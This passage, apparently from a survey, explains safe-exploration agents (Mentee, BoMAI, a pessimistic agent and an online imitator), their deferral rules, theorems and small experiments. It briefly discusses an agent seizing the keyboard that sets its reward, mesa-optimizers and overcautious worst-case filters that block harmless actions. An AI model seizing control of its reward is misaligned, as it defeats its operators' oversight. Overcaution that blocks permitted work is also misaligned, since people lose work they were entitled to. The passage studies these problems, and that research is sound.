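The No Heaven assumption is that no way of acting in the environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, provided such rewards never fill nearly its whole planning horizon. A dispenser that delivers a reward three times in four satisfies the assumption. The sturdy machine from Kosoy's setting violates it because its red lever gives a reward of 1 at every step, so an agent that has found the lever can stop exploring and lose nothing. The assumption seems mild for most real tasks. It also matters little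 for existing designs because, according to Cohen and colleagues, all known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even in environments that violate it.

Requiring success in every computable environment is more questionable. Under Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader pointed out that these environments include universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Someone who knows that the laws will not change does not need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen answered that one can only be pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The reader is right that nobody needs a surgical robot to rule out magic switches. The theorem is therefore an argument for giving up the guarantee, and the paper uses it that way.

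AIXI, the agent from Hutter's theory, never had the guarantee. It maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments and explores only when it expects this to increase its reward. In a simplified example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. A second action either gives 0 forever, which the agent at first considers 50% likely, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will always give 0. Trying again then has an expected value below 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops exploring.

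Another reader asked why the paper does not simply recommend such an agent. Cohen replied that how much the agent explores depends entirely on its prior, so nobody can say in general that it will balance learning and safety correctly. He would rather give it a mentor who acts as a parent. The paper compares this with childhood, when parents try to make sure that a child can break an arm but not a neck.

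### An agent with a mentor for whole episodes

In the forum post, Cohen writes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommends that a trusted person explore instead. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an earlier agent, BoMAI, that already used this idea. BoMAI runs in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward of the current episode. This design is meant to leave it with nothing to gain from power outside the room.

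Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn if a human mentor chooses all the actions. It multiplies this by a constant, caps the result at 1, and uses it as the probability of handing the episode to the mentor. Otherwise it plans with the single world-model it finds most probable. The amount it expects to learn from the mentor in an episode is the probability of handing over times the amount it expects to learn if it does, so it is proportional to the square of that probability. BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn, so the sum of these squares over all episodes is finite. Leaving out a constant, the mentor therefore controls at most about √N of the first N episodes, or 1,000 out of a million. In the limit, BoMAI gets at least as much reward per episode as its mentor. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version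 of this work, calls the rule a "principled approach to safe exploration that requires rapidly diminishing oversight".

### When Mentee defers

Mentee runs without episodes or resets, so it has to decide at every step whether to act or defer to the mentor. It updates a posterior over environments at every step, and a posterior over the mentor's possible policies only when the mentor acts. When Mentee acts, it follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under its full posterior over environments.

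Information gain measures how much new evidence changes these beliefs. It is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and going from even odds to certainty gains 1 bit.

Suppose Mentee operates the machine with the two levers. It gives even odds to the fragile and the sturdy world, and even odds to a mentor who never pulls the red lever and one who pulls it 20% of the time. It therefore expects a red pull with probability 10%. A red pull would tell it which world it is in and which mentor it has, for a gain of 2 bits. A green pull would teach it nothing about the world and would lower the probability of the mentor who sometimes pulls red from 50% to 44%, a gain of 0.009 bits. The expected gain from one deferral is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.009, or about 0.21 bits. The expected gain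 falls to 0.09 bits after 10 green pulls and to 0.014 bits after 21.

Learning something may take several steps in a row, so Mentee considers stretches of every length. Its probability of deferring is

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) Vₘ,ₖ},

where m is the length of a stretch and k, which runs from 0 to m − 1, is how many steps ago it would have begun. Vₘ,ₖ is the information that the agent expected, at that earlier moment, to gain from m steps under the mentor. The constant η sets how readily the agent defers and has nothing to do with Kosoy's threshold. The weights add up to 1, with ½ for stretches of one step, 1/6 for two steps and 1/12 for three. In the lever example with η = 1, the one-step term contributes about 10% to the probability of deferring at the start and 0.7% after 21 green pulls.

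The terms with k above 0 give the agent a chance to continue a stretch it has already begun. It never commits to finishing one, and draws again at every step. Inq works the same way, and its designers explain that if an agent were committed to long expeditions, its value would repeatedly plummet.

### Why not defer on a schedule?

Mentee's probability of deferring rises again whenever it reaches a step where it still has something to learn from the mentor. A simpler rule would be to defer at step t with probability 1/t. This can be enough in an MDP with finitely many states, but a general environment may have features that appear only rarely. If something important is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected total number of deferrals at those steps is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so the agent would probably never learn what the mentor does there. A schedule that declines more slowly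 works for this case but fails for still rarer events. Rules that count visits to each state don't work in general environments either, because the agent may never see the same state twice.

A schedule can work if the guarantee is weaker. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that begins a stretch of mentor control at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the stretches slowly lengthen. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor at all but a vanishing share of steps, and they give a rate. The agent may still do badly at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, because those steps are a vanishing share of the total. It also relies on mentors for a very long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's formulas imply that mentors control about 70% of the steps around the millionth and 4% around the trillionth.

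### The guarantee and what it leaves out

Cohen and colleagues assume realizability for both the environment and the mentor's policy, and a finite initial entropy. They prove that, with probability 1, the chance of deferring goes to zero and the value of Mentee's policy is, in the limit, at least as high as that of the mentor's policy. The mentor need not be close to optimal, and Mentee may surpass them.

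The first result holds because Mentee has only a finite amount of information to gain, and it would gain an infinite amount if it kept deferring to the mentor with more than some fixed probability. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over. Its predictions about its own policy become accurate regardless, as any Bayesian agent's do. Mentee picks the policy with the highest predicted value, so if the mentor's policy were better by some fixed margin, Mentee would eventually predict this and change its policy.

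These predictions become accurate only for a fixed number of steps ahead, so the theorem requires a bounded horizon. For any small share, such as 1%, there must be a fixed number of steps such that, at every time step, the rewards beyond it carry at most that share of the total weight on future rewards. A constant discount factor of 0.99 meets this condition, with 459 steps for a 1% share. Weighting the reward at step t by 1/t² does not, because the agent becomes more farsighted over time.

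The theorem gives no rate. Mentee must draw "defer" ten times in a row to gain what a ten-step stretch offers, which is unlikely when the probability of deferring at each step is small. So the proof limits the use of long stretches much less tightly than BoMAI's proof limits whole episodes.

The theorem also does not guarantee safety while Mentee is learning. The paper says that Mentee explores safely but that poor generalization could lead it to destruction while it exploits. This could easily happen with the lever machine. Suppose Mentee starts out 60% sure that the machine is sturdy. It values pulling the red lever at 0.6 and the green one at 0.5, so the first time it acts for itself it pulls red, with what it believes is a 40% chance of breaking the machine. Watching the mentor pull green a hundred times first would not help, because Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are separate from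 its beliefs about the world, so it does not take the mentor's avoidance of a lever as a sign of danger. Kosoy's agent does, because each of its hypotheses pairs a world with an advisor who is sane in that world.

A broken machine would not violate the theorem, because a mentor who took over at that point would also earn 0. The agent's exploration is therefore safe only in a narrow sense, since it can still make a fatal error on its own initiative. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, addresses this weakness directly.

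### Twenty runs on a grid with traps

Mentee is uncomputable with a prior over all computable environments, so it cannot be implemented in that form. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) does not establish exactly how uncomputable it is, but suspects that it may be less computable than AIXI. The experiment in the joint paper, which was Catt's main contribution, used agents with a much smaller set of hypotheses and approximate planning.

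The environment was a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing one. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Every agent initially assigned equal probability to the four possible contents of each cell and planned six steps ahead. Mentee also assumed that in each cell the mentor chose at random from some fixed set of directions.

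Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and than three other agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Its probability of deferring declined slowly, and it was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The other agents had no mentor, so the comparison mainly shows how useful it is to have one who knows where the traps are. It does not test Mentee's rule for deciding when to defer against a simpler rule, which might do as well in a small grid. The set of mentor policies that Mentee considered included the real one, as the theorem requires, so the runs provide little evidence about how Mentee would perform if the set left it out.

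## Planning for the worst plausible world: the pessimistic agent, 2020

Mentee leaves all its exploration to the mentor, but it still pulls the red lever once it is 60% sure that the machine is sturdy. Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a mentor, but it judges each plan by its outcome in the least favorable world that the agent still considers plausible. A 40% chance of breaking the machine is therefore enough to stop the agent from pulling the red lever.

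In a complex environment, a designer can't list every bad outcome and program the agent to avoid them all, so the aim is to avoid failures that nobody has listed in advance. One shortcut would be to let the agent take only actions it has already seen the mentor take in the same state. Cohen and Hutter think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, however, states rarely recur, and an action that was safe in some state last year may be dangerous there now.

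### Choosing by the worst case

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models and a prior over them. Each world-model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, and as with Mentee, these may depend on the whole history. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule and ranks the models from most to least probable.
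2. It goes down the ranking and keeps models until their probabilities add up to more than β.
3. For every policy it could follow, it works out the expected discounted reward under each model it has kept, and takes the lowest of these numbers. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Suppose the agent gives the sturdy world 60% and the fragile world 40%. With β at 0.95, it has to keep both worlds. The worst case is then 0 for the red lever and ½ for the green lever, so it pulls green. With β at 0.5, the sturdy world's 60% is enough by itself, and the agent pulls red. As β approaches 0, the agent plans with only its most probable model.

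If later evidence favors a model excluded in step 2, the agent takes that model into account again, whereas Kosoy's agent removes unlikely hypotheses permanently.

The agent behaves as if an opponent looks at its plan and then chooses the world. Cohen and Hutter adapted this rule from an agent that Sunehag and Hutter described in 2015, which plans for the best plausible world because optimism encourages exploration. Heger had already proposed a learning rule in 1994 that maximizes the worst possible return, but Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that pessimism this extreme does more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's agent is less extreme because the parameter β lets it disregard the least probable part of its beliefs.

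Engineers also have methods for planning when the transition probabilities of an MDP are only approximately known. Cohen and Hutter object that these methods require approximate knowledge of every state, including disastrous ones that an agent could only have learned about by visiting them.

### When the agent defers

An agent that avoids whatever might go wrong learns little, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent keeps a second posterior, over possible mentor policies. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, as in posterior sampling, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, such as one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

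In the lever example, suppose the agent also thinks the mentor is equally likely to never pull the red lever or to pull it 20% of the time. Only the combination of the sturdy world and the mentor who sometimes pulls the red lever would earn more than ½ per step, at 0.6. The agent draws this combination with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and the random amount is below 0.1 one time in 20, so the agent defers on 1.5% of steps. A single red pull that leaves the machine running then shows the agent that the world is sturdy, as it does for Kosoy's agent.

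The agent also defers whenever even its best policy has a pessimistic value of 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition. Suppose it gives a 10% probability to a third world in which the green lever is the one that breaks the machine. With β at 0.95, it must keep this world too, so either lever might break the machine and the agent defers immediately. Once the mentor has pulled the green lever without harm, this rules out the third world, and the agent can pull green by itself.

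### At least as good as the mentor, eventually

The agent has the same two performance guarantees as Mentee: its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the limit, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter again assume realizability for both the world and the mentor. They also require every reward the agent actually receives to exceed some fixed positive amount.

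The proof begins with a lemma called Merging of Top Opinions. Under this lemma, all the models that the agent keeps in step 2 assign, in the long run, nearly the same probabilities to future events as the true world does. Hutter had already shown that, for any single model, either its predictions merge with the truth or its probability goes to zero. That result is not enough here, because the agent may keep different models at different steps, and an endless succession of wrong models might each spend a short time near the top. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by showing that the limits of all the models' probabilities add up to 1. Probability therefore cannot keep shifting to new models, so after some time the agent keeps only models from one finite set, all of which merge with the truth.

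The lemma covers only the agent's actual behavior, so two models can disagree forever about the red lever if nobody ever pulls it. To show that the agent catches up with the mentor, Cohen and Hutter assume the contrary, for example that the mentor's policy is better by 0.07 infinitely often. The probabilities of the true world and the true mentor-model never fall below some minimum, so the agent would keep drawing this pair. The random amount would be smaller than the gap often enough that the agent would keep deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row. It would then learn accurately what the mentor earns over the next 10 steps, or the next 100. The pessimistic values would reflect any advantage within that time, and the agent would adopt the better policy. However many steps the argument covers, any remaining advantage must come from later rewards. But with a discount factor of 0.99, all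 rewards 265 or more steps away together carry less than 7% of the total weight, so they cannot produce an advantage of 0.07.

Once the mentor has no advantage, the agent defers only if the random amount is very close to zero, so deferring becomes less and less likely. In a comment on the forum post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Rohin Shah summarized this as a finite number of queries, but the proof doesn't show that. If the probability of deferring at step t were 1/t, for example, it would go to zero, but the probabilities would sum to infinity and the agent could defer infinitely many times. Only the zero condition is certain to occur a finite number of times.

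Neither result comes with a rate. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance bound for any agent in environments this general, apart from bounds on how well it predicts the results of its own behavior. The lever machine shows how slow the agent can be. Suppose the machine is sturdy and the mentor pulls red 20% of the time. The agent is certain to see a red pull eventually, but every green pull makes it defer less often. With each deferral, the chance that the mentor has pulled only green is multiplied by 0.8, while the average wait for the next deferral is multiplied by nearly 1.25. Each possible further deferral therefore adds at least 33 steps to the expected wait for a red pull. Since there is no limit to how many deferrals it may take, the expected wait is infinite.

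As with Mentee, the comparison with the mentor starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so any guarantee against breaking the machine has to come from a separate theorem.

### A copy of the world that stops paying

Cohen and Hutter call this the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as someone pushing a certain red button. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes E, over its entire run, unless the mentor has caused it first.

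The proof compares the true world, μ, with an imaginary world, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. Until E happens, both worlds predict the same observations and rewards, so no evidence can favor one over the other and the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value, c_E.

The models that the agent disregards in step 2 have a combined probability below 1 − β, so if the copy's probability exceeds 1 − β, the agent must keep it. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of 0. If some other plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that plan. If no plan does, the zero condition makes the agent defer. The agent doesn't cause E in either case.

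A misleading run of observations could favor some other model and lower the probabilities of the true world μ and the copy until the agent disregards both. Cohen and Hutter bound this risk by looking at 1 divided by the probability of μ. The expected value of this number never changes, like that of a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, since otherwise the game would be profitable on average. The probability of μ therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its starting value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* and note that it is tight, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

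Putting the pieces together, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world, c_E is the copy's prior as a fraction of w(μ), and 1 − β is the share of its beliefs that the agent may disregard. The product c_E w(μ) is the copy's own prior, so the chance of failure is at most the disregarded share divided by that prior.

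Suppose w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is 0.01, so the copy's prior is 0.001. To keep the chance of failure at or below 5%, the disregarded share can be at most 5% of 0.001, or 0.00005, so β must be at least 0.99995. The agent then fails only if the probability of μ falls from 0.1 to 0.005, the twentyfold drop in the gambling argument. The table gives the β needed for a 5% chance of failure in this case and two others.

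| Prior of the true world, w(μ) | Relative weight of the copy, c_E | Smallest β | Share the agent may disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99955 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.999999995 | 1 in 200 million |

The prior of the true world matters least, according to Cohen and Hutter, because the mentor could act alone for a while before the agent starts. The agent's beliefs at the end of this period would serve as its new prior, and the true world might be quite probable by then. The relative weight of the copy, c_E, is harder to improve, because the copy's probability rises and falls with that of μ and uneventful experience leaves the ratio unchanged. With a prior that halves the weight of a model for every extra bit in its description, an event that takes 20 bits to describe has a c_E of about one in a million. More complicated disasters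 have a smaller c_E, so they require a β closer to 1.

The proof establishes slightly more than the theorem, which deals with one event at a time. The guarantee can fail only if the probability of μ falls, and this condition is the same for every event. At a β of 0.99995, the 5% therefore covers all events with a c_E of at least 0.01 together, and the designer does not have to know which events these are. This is the strongest feature of the result. But the copies for these events must share the 90% of the prior that μ does not have, so at most 900 of them can have a prior of 0.001 or more, which is few for a machine with many ways to do harm.

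### Which events the theorem covers

An event is again a set of histories, and it happens when the agent's history, including its latest action, belongs to the set. The designer doesn't have to define the set, but must know roughly how much computation it takes to recognize the event. Cohen and Hutter's world-models include everything that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can also recognize E within slightly tighter limits, then simulating the true world while checking for E at every step stays within the original limits, so the copy is among the agent's models. In the forum post, Cohen finds the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead" most interesting. To avoid it, a designer would need only an upper limit on the computation required to recognize it.

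The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately, which leaves a loophole. Suppose an automated car is about to hit a wall whichever way it steers. Every action now has a pessimistic value of 0, so the car hands control to its mentor, who hits the wall. The theorem still holds because the mentor took the last action. Cohen answers that taking an action that will eventually cause E with at least some given probability is also an event, so the theorem applies to it directly. The agent would then avoid the turn that made the crash likely. However, recognizing such an action requires predicting its consequences, which may take far more computation than recognizing a crash.

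Let E be the set of all actions that the mentor would never take. Since the mentor never takes an action in E, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent is probably never the first to take one, the agent probably takes only actions that the mentor has some chance of taking. Kosoy's agent has a similar property, but she builds it into the rule for delegating and assumes that the advisor is sane. The pessimistic agent gets this property from worst-case planning, provided that a program within the limits can tell which actions the mentor would never take.

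The other corollary, about incentives, is that with high probability no future event is useful to the agent as a means to reward, because every plan that continues after the event has a pessimistic value of 0. Cohen and Hutter call this fairly trivial, but it bears on a familiar worry about reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent might believe that the reward reflects the operator's satisfaction, or that it is whatever number someone types. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects that seizing it would, in the worst case, make the operator dissatisfied and the reward low, so it leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen suspects that a much lower β is enough for this than the formal theorem requires. Cohen and Hutter present the argument informally and ask readers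 to demand more rigor from reassurances than from warnings.

### The coin-flip mentor

A small example shows that the agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1, a possibility Cohen and Hutter had wondered about. The only actions are heads, with reward 1, and tails, with reward ½. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is ¾.

In the limit, the agent must do at least as well as the mentor from every point in its history. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that alternated between tails and heads would have a value of about 0.7487 whenever tails came next, just under the mentor's ¾. To meet the guarantee, the pessimistic agent has to choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. The proof's margin above half is small (about 50.07% heads for this discount factor), but any fixed margin lets an observer eventually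 distinguish the agent from a fair coin. An agent that only imitated its mentor would keep choosing tails half the time.

To see how the example bears on the precedent theorem, consider an observer who weighs two hypotheses, a fair coin and a coin with a slight bias toward heads. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% certain of the bias. A mentor acting alone would cause E with only a small probability. Cohen and Hutter note that with the pessimistic agent in charge, E happens with probability 1 at every β. If the agent's world-models cover E, the precedent theorem implies that the agent is probably not the first to cause it. For β close to 1, both results can hold only if, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the count close to the threshold, one of the mentor's own flips nearly always pushes the observer's certainty past 99%.

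A mentor who is normally very unlikely to cause a disaster may thus be almost certain to cause it in the situations where the agent hands over to the mentor. Cohen's thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), restates the result for novel events "that a mentor would never cause", and the word "never" is necessary.

### What has to be true

The theorem does not settle who is at fault when the mentor acts, so a designer who wants E never to happen needs a mentor who avoids it everywhere, including in unfamiliar situations late in the agent's run. A single lapse also sets a precedent. If a surgeon who mentors a robot once skips a safety check and nothing bad follows, the rewards continue and refute the copy that predicted zeros. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the robot won't skip the check. Skipping it a second time is a separate event with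 its own copy, but this event takes slightly longer to describe, so avoiding it requires a slightly higher β.

The agent's world-models must include both the true world and its copy. If the true world is missing, the models the agent keeps may all predict that a fatal action is safe, and taking the worst case among them does not help. The safety proof does not use the agent's beliefs about the mentor, so the precedent theorem would still hold if the agent misjudged its mentor, though the agent could then defer too rarely and get too little reward.

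The minimum reward matters only for performance. The agent's models must include a possible reward of 0, but the agent must never receive one, so that the worst case in its models is worse than anything real. If designers gave rewards of 0, the zero condition might recur forever and the agent might never stop deferring. The safety results would still hold, as Cohen points out in the forum post on Cohen and Hutter's agent.

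### Harmless firsts

The proof does not require E to be bad. The copy predicts that all reward ends after E, whether E is a massacre or the first use of a new kind of suture. The agent is therefore equally cautious about any new event that is simple enough to describe.

Some novelties arrive whatever the agent does, such as the millionth step of its run. One possible world-model predicts that all rewards stop at that step. Suppose the agent keeps this model while it pulls the green lever. Ten steps before the millionth, its pessimistic value has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05, because the model predicts only ten more rewards, and the agent defers to the mentor much more often. At the millionth step, every plan has a pessimistic value of 0, and the mentor takes over. Once a reward arrives as usual, it refutes the model and the agent resumes acting on its own, so this kind of novelty only takes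 up some of the mentor's time.

There are a great many such novelties. At each step, some events have not yet happened but eventually will. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions however much data their developers collect. For a fixed β, only finitely many events are simple enough to trigger the zero condition, so it eventually stops occurring, but simple surprises may continue for an extremely long time first.

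A novelty that the agent would have to cause itself is a bigger problem. A surgical robot with a safe routine has a plan with a positive pessimistic value, so it does not meet the zero condition and need not ask about the new suture, which it never uses. More experience with the old suture does not help, because only using the new one could refute the copy that predicts disaster. The robot can learn that the new suture is harmless only if it defers for some other reason and the mentor happens to try it.

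Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem for worst-case methods, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. Citing Cohen and Hutter, they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior. They also ran a test without a mentor, in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. A safety filter blocked an action if any sufficiently plausible theory put its risk above a set limit. When the set of plausible theories was large, the filter blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When the set was small, the filter rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With a set of intermediate size, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a filter that averaged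 the risk over all theories. The test was small, but it gave no sign of a middle setting that avoids both problems.

### Whether a safe agent would be useful

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could still outperform a human mentor. They ask how often people fail to notice patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, and answer, with some hesitation, "very often". An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit all these patterns, but that β is far too low for the formal safety guarantee in any case in the table above. Even in the least demanding case, the agent could rely only on patterns it was at least 99.955% sure of, and people presumably overlook fewer of those.

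Cohen raises the same doubt in the forum post. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and he is unsure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Shah compares pessimism to proposals that penalize agents for having a large impact on the world. In both cases, he sees no clear reason to expect one general method to rule out every catastrophe and still compete with other AI techniques. He adds that an agent with a safe β may end up always deferring. The theorem excludes this, since the probability of deferring goes to zero for every β below 1, but it does not limit how long that takes.

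## Imitating the mentor and asking when the models disagree, 2021 to 2025

Kosoy's agent, Mentee and the pessimistic agent all try to maximize reward, so each needs a way to avoid disaster while doing so. The agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does not use reward. It only tries to choose actions with the same probabilities as its mentor (the "demonstrator" in the paper), and it lets the mentor choose the action at any step where it is unsure what those probabilities are.

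Imitation is harder than ordinary prediction because the imitator's actions affect which situations come next, so one early error can take it somewhere the mentor has never been. Earlier theorems avoided this problem by assuming that the environment restarts, which Cohen and colleagues compare to giving a driver a new car after every crash. A sales representative who emails clients can't restart those relationships. Their theorems allow the environment and the mentor to depend on the whole history, with no resets. The one general assumption is realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy must be on a countable list of models, each with a positive prior. The agent needs no model of the environment because it never predicts the effects of its actions.

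### Acting only where the models agree

At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each mentor-model by Bayes' rule, using only the steps on which the mentor acted.
2. It ranks the models and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
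4. It draws an action with these probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to ask the mentor to act.

Suppose the two-lever machine also allows waiting, and the imitator considers two models of its mentor equally likely. The mentor never pulls the red lever in the cautious model and pulls it 20% of the time in the bold one. The last column shows how often each action occurs, including the mentor's own choices, if the cautious model is correct.

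| Action | Cautious model | Bold model | Imitator acts alone | Total with a cautious mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lever | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Red lever | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait | 20% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Ask the mentor | – | – | 20% | – |

The imitator never pulls the red lever by itself until it has dropped the cautious model. Each time the mentor pulls green, the cautious model gains probability. With α at 1%, the imitator drops the bold model after 16 green answers, which takes 100 steps on average, and then never asks the mentor again. If the mentor is bold, a single red pull rules out the cautious model, and the imitator starts pulling red 20% of the time. There is a 1% chance that 16 green answers come first, in which case the imitator would copy the wrong model forever, though here the error only makes it too careful.

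### A limit on the number of questions

Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most

S = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the prior probability of the true mentor-model. This allows infinitely many questions, but they have to thin out. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 63,000 times in the first billion. In general, the expected number of questions in T steps is at most S^(1/3) T^(2/3), which is sublinear. Mentee and the pessimistic agent have no such rate. Cohen and colleagues believe that theirs are the first finite error bounds for any agent in environments this general, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning is the harder problem.

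θ is cubed, rather than squared, because the imitator learns only when it asks. θ, the probability of asking, also measures how much the kept models disagree. If the imitator saw the mentor's choice at every step, the squares of this disagreement would have a finite expected sum, because models that keep predicting badly lose probability. But it sees the choice only with probability θ, which adds the third factor of θ.

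S can be enormous. In the lever example it is 180 million, while the true sum with a cautious mentor is about 0.8. The limit on questions exceeds the number of steps until T reaches S, so in this example it doesn't restrict questions during the first 180 million steps. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, and halving the prior of the true model multiplies it by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether anyone can improve it. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first usually raises w, but it helps little if each wrong model differs from the true one at only one step.

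They also tested the method on a small simulated problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as a Michelin star or vegetarian options. She includes each feature for each client with a probability of ⅓, ⅔ or 1, which gives 531,441 possible mentors. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times (± 53) in 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, so the imitator can do far better than its guarantee, at least when the list contains the true mentor and the models are this simple.

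### How much likelier a bad event becomes

The safety results hold as long as the imitator never drops the true mentor-model, and the chance that it ever does is at most α/w, or 2% in the lever example. While the true model is on the list, the imitator acting alone never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. The mentor's own choices add θ times the mentor's probability, so each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as if the mentor acted alone. The cautious mentor waits 20% of the time, and this rises to 24% with the imitator in charge.

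These factors multiply over a run. If ten waits in a row at the start would ruin the machine, the mentor has a 1 in 9.8 million chance of doing this and the imitator has a 1 in 1.6 million chance, about six times as high. The factor then approaches 1 as the questions become rarer. An action that the mentor would never take still has a probability of zero.

For events that are merely rare, the general bound is far weaker. Suppose the mentor would cause a bad event with probability p within t steps. Leaving out a small correction, the probability that the imitator causes it while the true model is on the list is at most

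t²S / (ln(t²S / 27p))³.

This bound goes to zero with p, but only as fast as a power of a logarithm. The limit on questions holds only on average, and a rare event may occur in exactly the runs where the imitator asks far more than usual, so Cohen and colleagues could not prove a good bound on the ratio of the two probabilities. In the lever example with t = 1,000, p would need more than 100,000 zeros after the decimal point before the formula gave a risk below 1%. Even a thousand waits in a row, with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹⁹, is much too likely for that. The useful part of the guarantee therefore concerns events the mentor would never cause.

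The comparison with the mentor also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the environment and the mentor must react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A patient who panics on learning that a machine chose the drug would violate fairness. In return, the theorem needs no upper limit on how bad an event can be, whereas earlier work on imitation assumed one.

### No better than the mentor

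On a sturdy machine, a perfect imitator of the mentor from Kosoy's lever example earns 0.6 per step forever, while Kosoy's agent earns 1 per step after seeing a single red pull. An imitator can save the mentor's time, but it is not designed to improve on the mentor's choices, and it repeats the mentor's errors as often as the mentor makes them.

This limit is also the source of its safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six counterarguments. Most of these involve a subroutine inside the imitator. Cohen had addressed a similar worry in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, about mesa-optimizers, which are parts of a learned system that pursue goals of their own. If a model of the mentor contains a mesa-optimizer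 and suddenly disagrees with the true model, the imitator asks the mentor, as in Kosoy's defense against malign hypotheses. Cohen said that mesa-optimizers might still be hard to eliminate in practice.

### A penalty for departing from the imitator

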